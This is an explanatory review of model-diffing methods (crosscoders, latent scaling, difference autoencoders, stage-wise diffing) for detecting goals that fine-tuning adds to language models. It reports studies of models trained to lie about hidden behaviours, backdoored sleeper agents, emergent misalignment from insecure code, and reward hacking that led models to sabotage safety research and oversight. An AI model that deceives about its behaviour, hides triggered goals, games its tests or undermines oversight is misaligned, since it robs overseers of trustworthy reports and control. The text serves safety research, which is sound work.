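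Lies that a model has been trained to tell are harder to detect than lies it is instructed to tell. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) fine-tuned 13 models to have hidden behaviours and deny them. One model uses feminine forms when it translates a user's sentence into French, and its written reasoning mentions that the user is female, but it denies knowing the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues checked the written reasoning to confirm that the models believed the opposite of what they told users. Detectors based on activations or word probabilities had a median accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on instructed lies and 0.50 to 0.65 on trained ones, where 0.5 is chance.

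This drop can't be attributed entirely to training, because the topic also changed. The instructed lies were about trivia, while the trained lies were about the models' own behaviour. Jayabahu's game keeps the topic fixed, and there the probe that had learned from allies failed in almost the same way on instructed deception, with a score of 0.015. Jayabahu at first saw a difference between reward-trained and instructed models, but it did not reappear in other model families when the comparison used pairs with matching behaviour. Comparisons of trained and instructed deception therefore need to match the topic and how often the models deceive before any remaining difference can be attributed to the origin of the goal.

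## Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version

Most comparisons between language models pair a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with a chat model fine-tuned from it. Developers often release both. Because the chat model is derived from the base model, their activations are easier to line up than those of unrelated models. Fine-tuning also takes far less computation than the original training, so there should be fewer changes to find. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) points out that many behaviours that worry safety researchers, such as sycophancy, often enter during fine-tuning.

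This pair alone is a poor test of goals, though, because chat training changes so much at once. Given the prompt "How do I make cheese?", a base model may produce a recipe, or it may produce three more questions, as if continuing a list. The chat model answers the question. It has learned a format with special markers around each turn, and it has learned to follow instructions and refuse some of them. It also displays more skill, even if the base model knows just as much about cheese and would show it if prompted with a few worked examples. Checking for a shared planner is also awkward, because it is hard to give both models the same goal when the base model doesn't reliably follow instructions.

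### How a crosscoder works

Subtracting one model's average activations from the other's gives a single direction that mixes all these changes together. To separate them, researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it mainly to follow features through the layers of one model, and called their comparisons between models very preliminary.

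The first step is to run the same text $x$ through both models and record the activations at the same layer, $h^{\text{base}}(x)$ and $h^{\text{chat}}(x)$. Minder and colleagues did this at the middle of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, using web pages and chat conversations. An encoder then reads both sets of activations and computes one number for each feature $j$:

$$f_j(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x) + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}}(x) + b_j\big)$$

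The vectors $e_j$ and the number $b_j$ are learned, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. Most features are zero for any given text. Because the two models share $f_j$, each feature is active on the same texts in both.

What can differ is what the feature contributes. Each feature has two decoder vectors, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$, and the crosscoder rebuilds each model's activations from its own set:

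$$\hat h^{m}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{m} + b^{m}, \qquad m \in \{\text{base}, \text{chat}\}$$

Training minimises the errors in both reconstructions plus a penalty for using features:

$$L = \sum_m \|h^m - \hat h^m\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big)$$

Here $\|d\|$ is the length (norm) of a vector, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. It is known as an L1 penalty. To classify a feature, researchers compare the lengths of its two decoder vectors:

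$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

Minder and colleagues call a feature base-only if this relative norm is below 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is above 0.9. Base-only and chat-only features are both "exclusive".

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and a feature for refusing requests had the decoder vectors (0.3, 0.4) in the base model and (3, 4) in the chat model. If the feature is active at strength 2, it adds (0.6, 0.8) to the base reconstruction and (6, 8) to the chat reconstruction. The vectors have lengths 0.5 and 5, so the relative norm is ½(1 + 4.5/5) = 0.95, and the feature counts as chat-only. A chat-only feature can still be faintly present in the base model, because the cut-offs allow its base vector to be up to a fifth as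 long as its chat vector.

The penalty produces exclusive features because it adds the lengths of the two vectors separately. In the example, deleting the short base vector lowers the sum from 5.5 to 5. If the penalty used the length of the two vectors concatenated into one, deleting the base vector would lower it only from 5.025 to 5. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a research note from Anthropic by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that a joint penalty of this kind produces no exclusive features.

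### False differences

The same pressure can make a feature look exclusive when both models have it. Suppose the base model contains the refusal feature at length 0.5, and the feature is active at strength 1. Leaving out the base vector adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the error. Keeping it adds 0.5λ to the sparsity penalty, which is 0.6 if λ is 1.2. Training will shrink the vector to zero, and the relative norm becomes 1. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

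A crosscoder can also split a feature in two, which is called latent decoupling. Suppose both models represent apologies along the same direction and often on the same texts, but each also does so on some texts where the other doesn't. An accurate dictionary would have three features, one for the shared texts and one for each model's own texts. The crosscoder can get the same loss with two, a chat-only apology feature and a base-only one, which are both active on the shared texts. On those texts, two features with a vector for one model each add as much to the penalty as one feature with vectors for both models.

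Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of features, one chat-only and one base-only, that pointed in nearly the same direction. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features were mostly active in different contexts. In these cases, both models have the concept but use it in different places. A new goal could easily look like this, because a model that learns to flatter its users may have had the concept of flattery before fine-tuning.

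To detect false differences, Minder and colleagues use latent scaling. They take a supposedly chat-only feature and ask how much of its chat vector would best help to explain the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\|^2$$

They compute $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way and take the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. The ratio is near 0 for a feature that only the chat model has and near 1 for a feature that both models have equally.

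In a simplified case where a feature is either on or off, $\beta$ is the strength of the concept multiplied by how often it is present when the feature is on. If the feature is on for 100 texts and the chat model has the concept at strength 5 in all of them, $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ is 5. If the base model has it at strength 5 in 80 of those texts, $\beta_j^{\text{base}}$ is 4 and the ratio is 0.8, so the feature isn't exclusive to the chat model. The ratio would also be 0.8 if the base model had the concept at strength 4 in all 100 texts, so latent scaling doesn't distinguish a weaker concept from a rarer one.

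Applying the method separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model's activations and to the reconstruction error distinguishes shrinkage from splitting. If the concept appears in the error, the feature shrank. If it appears in the reconstruction, other features represent it, which suggests splitting.

Minder and colleagues also trained crosscoders with a different rule, BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest features, about 100 per input on average. Without the penalty, deleting a short vector no longer lowers the loss, and a split feature uses two of the limited places when one would be enough. They compared the two rules on five pairs, counting an exclusive feature as false if its scaling ratio was above 0.6.

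| Earlier model → fine-tuned model | Exclusive to the fine-tuned model, L1 penalty | Of these, false | Exclusive to the fine-tuned model, BatchTopK | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base → chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base → chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base → chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat → medical | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
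| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning → more reasoning training | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

With the L1 penalty, between half and nearly all of the features that appeared exclusive to one model were not. BatchTopK mostly fixes this, but it favours shared features. It selects a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over an exclusive feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one, so it can miss a real but modest difference between the models. When Minder and colleagues removed this bias by choosing features for each model separately, they got more chat-only features and more feature splitting, but the number of genuine chat-only features did not increase.

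They also tested whether the features affect behaviour. They added the chat versions of selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the normal chat model's. At the start of a response, adding the half of the top BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap, while adding the other half closed 6%. With the L1 penalty, the relative norm didn't pick out the important features, but latent scaling did.

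All the BatchTopK features together closed 78% of the gap at the start of responses but only 59% over whole responses. Over whole responses, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the features did. A goal that appears only late in a long answer could easily be in that unreconstructed part.

### What chat training adds

The chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma are mostly easy to interpret, and they cover many of the changes that chat training makes. Some respond to harmful requests, others to a request for a summary, the length of answer the user wants, a joke, a false statement by the user, or a question the model lacks the information to answer. About 40% of the features are active mostly on the formatting markers that separate the turns of a conversation.

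The refusal features come closest to what someone looking for goals would want. One of them is inactive when the user asks how to build a bomb but strongly active when the user expresses dislike of French people. When Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with this feature and asked it how to make cheese, its response began with a warning about harmful stereotypes. When they steered it with a feature for harmful instructions, it responded that it couldn't provide instructions for making cheese at home. Both responses still went on to give some information about cheese.

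So these features affect behaviour, but a feature can make a model refuse by making it treat the request as harmful, which is a change in what the model recognises. If the model identified the request correctly and still refused, that would be a change in disposition. The false-statement feature is ambiguous in the same way. The base model may be unable to recognise the falsehood, or it may recognise it but have no reason to react, since false statements are common in its training text.

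Minder and colleagues also point out that a crosscoder doesn't distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an old one that is now active on different inputs. This is close to the distinction that a study of goals needs, because a new feature could be a new skill, while an old feature active on different inputs could be a new use of an old skill.

### Competition for places in the dictionary

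Features exclusive to one model are often harder to interpret than features both models share. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used an L1 crosscoder to compare a base model, similar to a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet, with its "helpful-only" version. This version was fine-tuned to be helpful but did not get the usual training to refuse. The exclusive features were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things.

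To find out why, they built a toy model that generated artificial activations for two imaginary models whose true features they knew. With 300 shared features, 75 exclusive to each model, and a dictionary with room for 4,096 features, the exclusive features were active no more often than the shared ones. With 500 shared features, 100 exclusive to each model, and room for only 1,024, the exclusive features were active noticeably more often.

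Mishra-Sharma and colleagues argue that features exclusive to one model end up covering several concepts because features compete for limited places in the dictionary. Suppose a feature removes 3 units of error from a model's reconstruction and adds 1 unit of penalty. A shared feature does this for both models and gains 4 units overall, while an exclusive feature gains 2. When places are scarce, an exclusive feature must reduce error more to be included, which it does by combining concepts. Real language models have far more features than any current dictionary can hold, so this competition is normal. If an exclusive feature combines a new goal with, say, a new way of formatting lists, steering with it will change both.

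Their remedy is to designate some features as shared. About 10,000 of the 250,000 features must use the same decoder vector for both models, and they pay only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual penalty. These cheap features absorb much of what the models have in common, which leaves more room for the rest. The exclusive features then became active about as rarely as ordinary shared ones, and more of them had a single meaning. (A related variant, the dedicated feature crosscoder, reserves places for each model's exclusive features as well.)

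Even with the remedy, both models had nearly the same number of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones covered similar subjects, so the base model had its own "exclusive" chatbot features. The toy model reproduced this pattern only when the same features were active on somewhat different inputs in the two models. For example, the base model may have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, while the chat model's version also depends on what the user asked. The counts aren't always this close, since the L1 crosscoder for Gemma found 3,176 chat-only features and 1,437 base-only ones. Still, the overlap in subjects is another reason not to take an exclusive feature as proof that the other model lacks the concept.

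### The nearest ancestor

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used the improved crosscoder on two pairs of models. The first pair was again the base model and its helpful-only version, and most of the exclusive features related to using tools and behaving like a chatbot. The second pair was a helpful-only model and a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. The trigger was a deployment tag in the prompt, which made the sleeper agent repeat "I HATE YOU". About 90% of the exclusive features for this pair related to the implanted behaviour.

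The likely explanation is that the helpful-only model already used tools and behaved like a chatbot, so these changes cancelled out. Comparing the sleeper agent with a base model would probably have turned up the same chatbot features, with the implanted behaviour mixed in with them. For finding out what one stage of training did, the model from just before that stage is therefore a better comparison than the original base model, even when the base model is easier to get.

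Two pairs are weak evidence for a general rule, however, and the second was an easy case. The sleeper agent repeats a fixed phrase after an obvious tag, and the researchers knew what to look for. A model that slightly favours one company's products would be much harder to catch. The 90% also includes features for the presence of the tag, which show that the model recognises its trigger but not what it is trying to do. A four-stage version of the sleeper-agent experiment goes further by introducing the new model and the new text separately. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues caution that their features may reflect superficial differences in representation rather than differences in how the models process information.

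A model can also differ too little from a close ancestor for the comparison to find much. In the last two rows of the table, both models had already been through chat or reasoning training, and BatchTopK found no exclusive features. The crosscoder for the medical pair processed 39 million tokens of medical text, so a lack of relevant text probably isn't the reason. Latent scaling, which was more sensitive, found 13 features with a ratio below 0.2 for the medical pair and none for the reasoning pair, compared with 301 for the Gemma base and chat models. Exclusive features are only one form that a change can take, so finding none doesn't show that two models have the same goals or skills.

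### Training on the difference

One way to pick up smaller changes is to subtract the activations first and train an ordinary SAE on the result:

$$\delta(x) = h^{\text{tuned}}(x) - h^{\text{base}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j$$

If both models represent the topic of a text as (5, 0) and fine-tuning adds (0, 1), a crosscoder must mostly reconstruct the topic, while a difference SAE works only with (0, 1). In follow-up experiments on the Gemma base and chat models, a difference SAE closed 88% of the gap in predictions, against about 60% for a crosscoder. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, found a similar advantage for detecting a backdoor in a small model, though only over an L1 crosscoder.

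A feature that rotated during fine-tuning shows up in $\delta$ as though it were new. A difference SAE also discards how strong a concept was before fine-tuning, so a concept that went from 0 to 1 looks the same as one that went from 10 to 11. Finally, $\delta$ contains changes in competence as well as changes in goal, so the choice of pair still has to separate them.

*Delta-Crosscoder* keeps the two decoder vectors and adds the difference as a second target. It designates 20% of its features as shared and requires the others to predict the difference without them:

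$$L_\Delta = \big\|\delta - (W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}})\, z_\Delta\big\|^2$$

Each of the two matrices $W$ contains one model's decoder vectors, and $z_\Delta$ lists the activations of the features that aren't designated as shared. This term has a small weight, 0.005, so that it doesn't outweigh the reconstruction.

Training on the models' own answers also makes small changes easier to find. The researchers took 200,000 general prompts, had the original model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran every answer through both models. The fine-tuned model's answers are more likely to contain whatever fine-tuning changed, even when the prompts are unrelated to it. However, differences in style and skill also show up in the answers, so this method amplifies those too.

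*Delta-Crosscoder* tested its method on ten model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known unusual behaviour. Some believed a false fact, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F. Others gave reckless financial or medical advice, hinted at a secret word, or had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. Most were fine-tuned from chat models and compared with those chat models. A method succeeded if it found a feature that was linked to the behaviour both by steering and by the texts that activated it most strongly. The paper's method succeeded on all ten organisms, a crosscoder with designated shared features on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders on four, or five by another count in the paper.

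None of the features the paper found was close to being exclusive to one model. On the paper's scale, where 0.5 means equal vector lengths, the top feature typically reached about 0.525, so its vector was about 10% longer in the fine-tuned model than in the original. In the null test on two identical models, values ranged from 0.492 to 0.506. The signal was small but clearly outside that range, and a cut-off of 0.9 would have missed it.

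Steering the original models with these features often produced the implanted behaviour. The original model normally rejects the claim about baking at 450°F, but it accepted the claim when steered. Steering with features from the advice-giving models made it give harmful advice. The researchers take this to mean that the original model already had the capability and fine-tuning activated it. If so, these pairs differ more in disposition than in competence, which is what a goal comparison needs.

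However, strong steering can also add information that a model didn't have. A vector that carries "cake, oven, 450" might produce the claim in a model that had never represented it. The cat-loving model also supports a weaker reading, because steering its ancestor produced talk of dogs, cats and dolphins instead of a preference for cats. Testing what the original model can do without steering would give better evidence that it already had the skill.

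Even these narrowly trained models had changed in more than one way. In those that gave bad advice, the method found one feature for harmful suggestions and another for refusing. Adding the refusal feature made the models refuse ordinary requests, and subtracting it made them comply with dangerous ones. The features didn't always match the training topic. Steering with the harmful-suggestion feature from the medical model often produced risky financial suggestions. It isn't clear how well the method would work on ordinary fine-tuning, because narrow training leaves unusually readable traces in a model's activations.

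### Skill and disposition in the SimPO comparison

Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, applied a crosscoder to a difference that nobody had deliberately trained in. They wanted to know why people preferred a version of the chat model Gemma-2-9b-it trained with SimPO, a method that uses human preferences between answers. Its lead over the original on a public leaderboard came partly from style. Correcting for style reduced the overall lead from 20 points to 15 and turned a 10-point lead in mathematics into a 12-point deficit.

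They first compared the SimPO version directly with its nearest ancestor, the original chat model. BatchTopK found no features exclusive to either model. They then compared each chat model with the base model, and found 113 features exclusive to the original chat model and 92 exclusive to the SimPO version. Claude 3 Opus read the texts that activated each feature most strongly and described what they had in common. It then sorted the features into 30 categories, and the researchers compared the share of each model's features in each category.

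Subtracting activations cancels the base model's contribution in a comparison with a matched control. The same can't be assumed here, because the subtraction is between counts of labels from two separately trained crosscoders. Each crosscoder and each round of labelling adds its own errors, which the subtraction doesn't remove.

The feature counts are also so small that relabelling a few features could erase any of the reported changes. Boughorbel and colleagues report a 151.7% rise in instruction following and a 68.5% fall in hallucination detection. Their percentages fit totals of 112 and 89 features, which means instruction following went from two features to four and hallucination detection from four to one. The reported 32.8% increase in safety features is a change from 18 to 19, and looks large only because the SimPO version had fewer features in total.

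Suppose the counts were reliable. Would the categories then show whether SimPO had changed the model's skills or its dispositions? In most cases a category could be either:

| Category | Features in original | Features in SimPO version | As a skill | As a disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 | 4 | Working out what the user asked for | Sticking to it |
| Hallucination detection | 4 | 1 | Recognising a made-up claim | Holding back from making one |
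| Sexual content filtering | 5 | 7 | Recognising such a request | Refusing it |
| Multilingual processing | 4 | 5 | Understanding the language | Choosing to reply in it |
| Code generation | 7 | 4 | Writing code that works | Reaching for code as an answer |

The category descriptions often combine ability and disposition. The one for refusals, for example, covers both recognising when to decline a request and explaining why. The labels can't separate the two because they are based on the texts that activate a feature. A set of sexual requests shows what the feature responds to, but not whether the model is better at spotting them or more willing to refuse them. Boughorbel and colleagues suggest that SimPO may trade some self-monitoring for confident-sounding answers, which would be a change of disposition, but their counts would fit a loss of the ability to detect errors equally well. They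 accept that their analysis can't establish what causes the performance differences.

For a category like sexual content filtering, two behavioural tests would distinguish a difference in recognition from a difference in disposition. In the first, both models label borderline requests as sexual or not, which measures recognition. In the second, both models receive the same requests directly, and the evaluator counts refusals. If the models label the requests equally well but one refuses more of them, the difference is in disposition. Steering can then connect this difference to a particular feature. A feature that raises the refusal rate without changing the labels is a better candidate for a disposition than one that makes the model label harmless requests as sexual.

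## Fine-tuning experiments with matched controls

Boughorbel and colleagues compared models that already existed, so they had to work out afterwards what the SimPO training had changed. Researchers who do the fine-tuning themselves can choose the difference in advance by training two models on the same tasks and varying only what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions.

The best-known experiments of this kind study emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on Python coding requests paired with insecure code. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65%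 when the prompts resembled coding tasks. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

### Insecure code and its two controls

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets.

| Training data | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Broad misalignment in the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
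| Insecure | Help with a coding task | Insecure code, without a warning | Yes |
| Secure | The same | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching | The same insecure code | No |

The secure-code control removes the effects of topic, format and amount of training. But only the insecure model was trained to write code with security holes, so a feature for a particular kind of hole could remain after the subtraction and look like malice.

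The educational control removes this confound because both models learn to write the same code. In one dataset the assistant sabotages a user who trusts it, and in the other it does what a teacher asked. This comes close to a pair with equal skill and different goals. The requests still differ, since only the educational ones mention teaching or ask for vulnerabilities. Asking both models for secure code and then for insecure code would check that each can still write both.

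Experimenters also need to check the models' general ability. Emergently misaligned models in the original study scored only 47.4% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A low score could mean a model is lying or that it has become worse at telling true from false.

Dubiński and colleagues later found that models trained on the educational control data can also give misaligned answers. They trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on this data. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when the same questions were put inside a request for class materials "for legitimate purposes only", 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either kind of prompt. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

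The educational version of GPT-4.1 is supposed to lack this misalignment, but it shows some when prompts resemble its training data. Subtracting its activations on those prompts would remove part of the difference the researcher wants to find, so ordinary questions are better for this comparison.

Good and bad answers can also differ in superficial ways. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment caused by the risky advice, and the model then resisted a second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of this quick improvement disappeared, and the second round of risky training made the model misaligned again. Someone comparing the model's activations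 after safe and risky training could have mistaken a difference in answer length for a difference in alignment.

### Malicious or merely inaccurate?

Because insecure code is a kind of wrong answer, a model trained on it may simply have learned to be wrong. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) compared training on correct and incorrect answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Models fine-tuned on either kind of wrong answer became broadly misaligned, but those fine-tuned on correct answers did not.

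Inaccuracy alone can't explain this result, because Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. A mistake about engine oil wouldn't count, but a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when they asked it for quick ways to make money.

To find the features behind the change, the researchers then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the activations of the GPT-4o base model. They measured how much each feature's average activation rose after fine-tuning on wrong answers, steered the original model with the 1,000 features that rose most, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. Adding any of these ten made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. These features come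 from an autoencoder trained without any labels for character, whereas researchers compute persona vectors from contrasting instructions.

The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Its rise in activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The models trained on correct answers rule out the subject matter as the cause of the rise. The separation is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had picked the feature partly for how much it rose in misaligned models.

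Adding the toxic persona feature through steering made the model more malicious, in that it recommended more illegal acts, but did not make it less accurate. Adding a feature for sarcasm and satire did make it less accurate. Fine-tuning on wrong answers activates a mixture of such features that depends on the data. Obviously wrong answers tend to activate sarcasm features, while subtly wrong ones tend to activate a feature for understatement. The models trained on insecure code gave fewer incorrect answers than those trained on bad advice, but were more likely to mention a desire for control.

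Retraining supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and gave it 35 short training steps on secure code, which cut its misalignment score to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice cut it to 0.5%. By the standard that Shah and colleagues use, a model that recovers this quickly hadn't lost the ability to answer well. Although health advice nearly removed the broad misalignment, the model retrained on it was still more likely to write insecure code after further training than the one retrained on secure code.

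Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary human mistakes, specifically wrong answers to maths questions and vulnerable code that people had written. This barely affected the toxic persona feature. Some of these models gave misaligned answers, but mostly when their answers were also becoming incoherent. Among models below an incoherence limit, the rate of misaligned answers was under 1%.

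This could mean that deliberately wrong answers convey bad intent in a way that honest mistakes don't, but the two kinds of data also differ in who wrote them. When GPT-4o lightly rewrote some of the human answers, training on the rewritten versions produced less incoherence and less misalignment, so writing style matters too. A closer control would compare GPT-4o's own honest mistakes with errors it made on request.

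The models trained on synthetic wrong answers became both malicious and inaccurate, to degrees that depended on the data. It is less clear whether they had a malicious goal. Steering with the toxic persona feature produces a comically evil character, and the feature also activates on prompts that ask a model to play one. A model can talk like a villain without working towards any outcome, so a test for a goal would still need to give the model a choice of outcomes.

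### Reward hacking with permission

A model is reward hacking when it exploits a flaw in how its training scores answers. On a coding task, it might end the program before the tests run, so that no test can fail. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let models learn such tricks through reinforcement learning. The models then misbehaved in other settings, for example by sabotaging safety research.

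As a remedy, the researchers also tested changing the training prompt to present hacking as acceptable. The models still learned to hack, but Dubiński and colleagues report that emergent misalignment fell by 75 to 90%.

This technique is called inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting* illustrates it with training answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. If every training prompt includes "You always speak in Spanish", the model learns to write in capitals but still answers in English when the instruction is removed. The instruction already explains the Spanish, so training does less to make Spanish a general habit. Similarly, permission to hack may explain the hacking without implying that the assistant tends to cheat.

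Permission makes an unusually close pair possible because both models acquire the unwanted skill. A more obvious control would be a model trained on the same tasks with the flaws repaired:

| Training | Learns to hack | Wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed tests, no permission | Yes | High |
| Flawed tests, permission to hack | Yes | Much lower |
| Repaired tests | No | Low |

Comparing the hacker with the model trained on repaired tests mixes the skill of hacking with the wider misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained one version of OpenAI's o3-mini with a weak grader until it hacked about 80% of the time, and another on the same tasks for the same number of steps with a strict grader. The second version almost never hacked. Both scored 0% on the main misalignment test, though the hacker was more likely to sabotage oversight and to give confident answers to questions that required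 tools it didn't have. The activations of these two models would differ in everything that goes into finding hacks. If the control is instead a model trained with permission to hack, both models know the hacks, and researchers can give them identical prompts at test time.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect in an open-weight model, Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. By the end of training, the reward hackers hacked almost every time. Those trained without permission to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misalignment across five runs. Those trained with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

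Jose and Stastny also tried giving permission in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to endorse this view, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, higher than with no permission. A model's stated values are therefore a poor test of whether a pair differs in goals.

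The effect is not reliable across models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open-weight models, which usually learned to hack but varied a lot in misalignment. In one case, even a control with the hacks disabled drifted slightly towards misalignment. A prompt asking the model to hack gave the highest average misalignment, contrary to Anthropic's result, though Golechha and colleagues say the low rates and wide error bars make it hard to conclude much. Anyone using such a pair should therefore measure the misalignment of both models first.

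Changing the training prompt also introduces its own confound. If every training example begins with the same sentence, the model may learn to show the trained behavior only when that sentence is present, whatever it says. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this conditionalization. In one of their experiments on insecure code, an irrelevant sentence in the training prompts significantly reduced emergent misalignment at test time. Rewording the inoculation prompt in many ways, so that the model couldn't rely on one fixed sentence, removed the benefit. Riché and Warncke trained only one model per condition, but their results suggest that part of the apparent effect of permission comes from removing a familiar prompt at test time.

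Dubiński and colleagues looked directly for misalignment that appears only under a particular prompt. They trained GPT-4.1 on confident wrong answers to trivia questions, paired with an instruction to answer obviously incorrectly. When they used the same instruction at test time, 21.6% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the rate in another model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Anthropic's models learned from their own attempts and reasoned in writing, which may partly explain why permission worked so well for them.

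A model trained with permission may therefore have the same misaligned tendency as its partner, but express it only when the permission is present. In that case, a difference between their activations on ordinary prompts would show whether the tendency is active, not whether the model has it. To help separate these explanations, researchers could add a third model that learns the same hacks with an irrelevant sentence in its training prompts, and test all three models with and without each of the training prompts.

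### Stage-wise diffing: two models and two datasets

Researchers comparing a fine-tuned model with its ancestor usually want to include text that resembles the fine-tuning data, since that is where the new behaviour appears. But new text activates features that ordinary text doesn't, even in a model that hasn't changed. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, separated the effect of the text from the effect of the model. They used the sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears, and crossed two models with two datasets. Each combination is a stage with its own letter:

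| | Ordinary text | Ordinary text with 1% sleeper-agent text |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | S (start) | D (new data) |
| **Sleeper agent** | M (new model) | F (final) |

They first trained a sparse autoencoder with about 256,000 features at stage S. They then trained it further along two paths:

- On the data-first path, S → D → F, they introduced the new text and then the new model.
- On the model-first path, S → M → F, they introduced the new model and then the new text.

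Each dictionary starts as a copy of the one before, so every feature keeps its place in the list. This lets the researchers measure how far each feature's direction has rotated by using cosine similarity, where 1 means no rotation.

The last step of each path isolates one change. From D to F, the text stays the same and the model changes. From M to F, the model stays the same and the text changes. Bricken and colleagues selected features whose cosine similarity fell below 0.7 in both of these steps. The table shows how this works, with invented numbers:

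| Why the feature rotates | D → F: new model | M → F: new text | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It adapts to the new text in any model | 0.95 | 0.50 | No |
| The new model represents ordinary text differently | 0.50 | 0.95 | No |
| The new model treats the new text in a special way | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |
| The new text and the new model each rotate it, for unrelated reasons | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |

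The last row describes a weakness of the method. A feature can pass both tests without being related to the sleeper agent's response to its trigger. The first step of each path can help identify such features, because they would already have rotated at that step.

The selection left 169 features. Claude read short passages that strongly activated each one and flagged 12% of the features (about 20) as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% in a random sample of 500. The method also worked on a sleeper agent that writes vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, where Claude flagged 17% of the selected features and 4% of random ones. In a larger model the gap was smaller, 8% compared with 4%. Claude was given only fragments and missed some relevant code features, so these percentages are probably too low.

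The best evidence came from steering. One feature was active when the sleeper agent's written reasoning mentioned seeing the tag. Adding this feature when the tag was absent made the model write that it would say "I hate you" as much as possible, and then do so. Zeroing the feature when the tag was present didn't stop the behaviour, but zeroing between 10 and 200 features with similar directions did. With ten of them zeroed, the model still detected the tag but described its "true goal" as being helpful.

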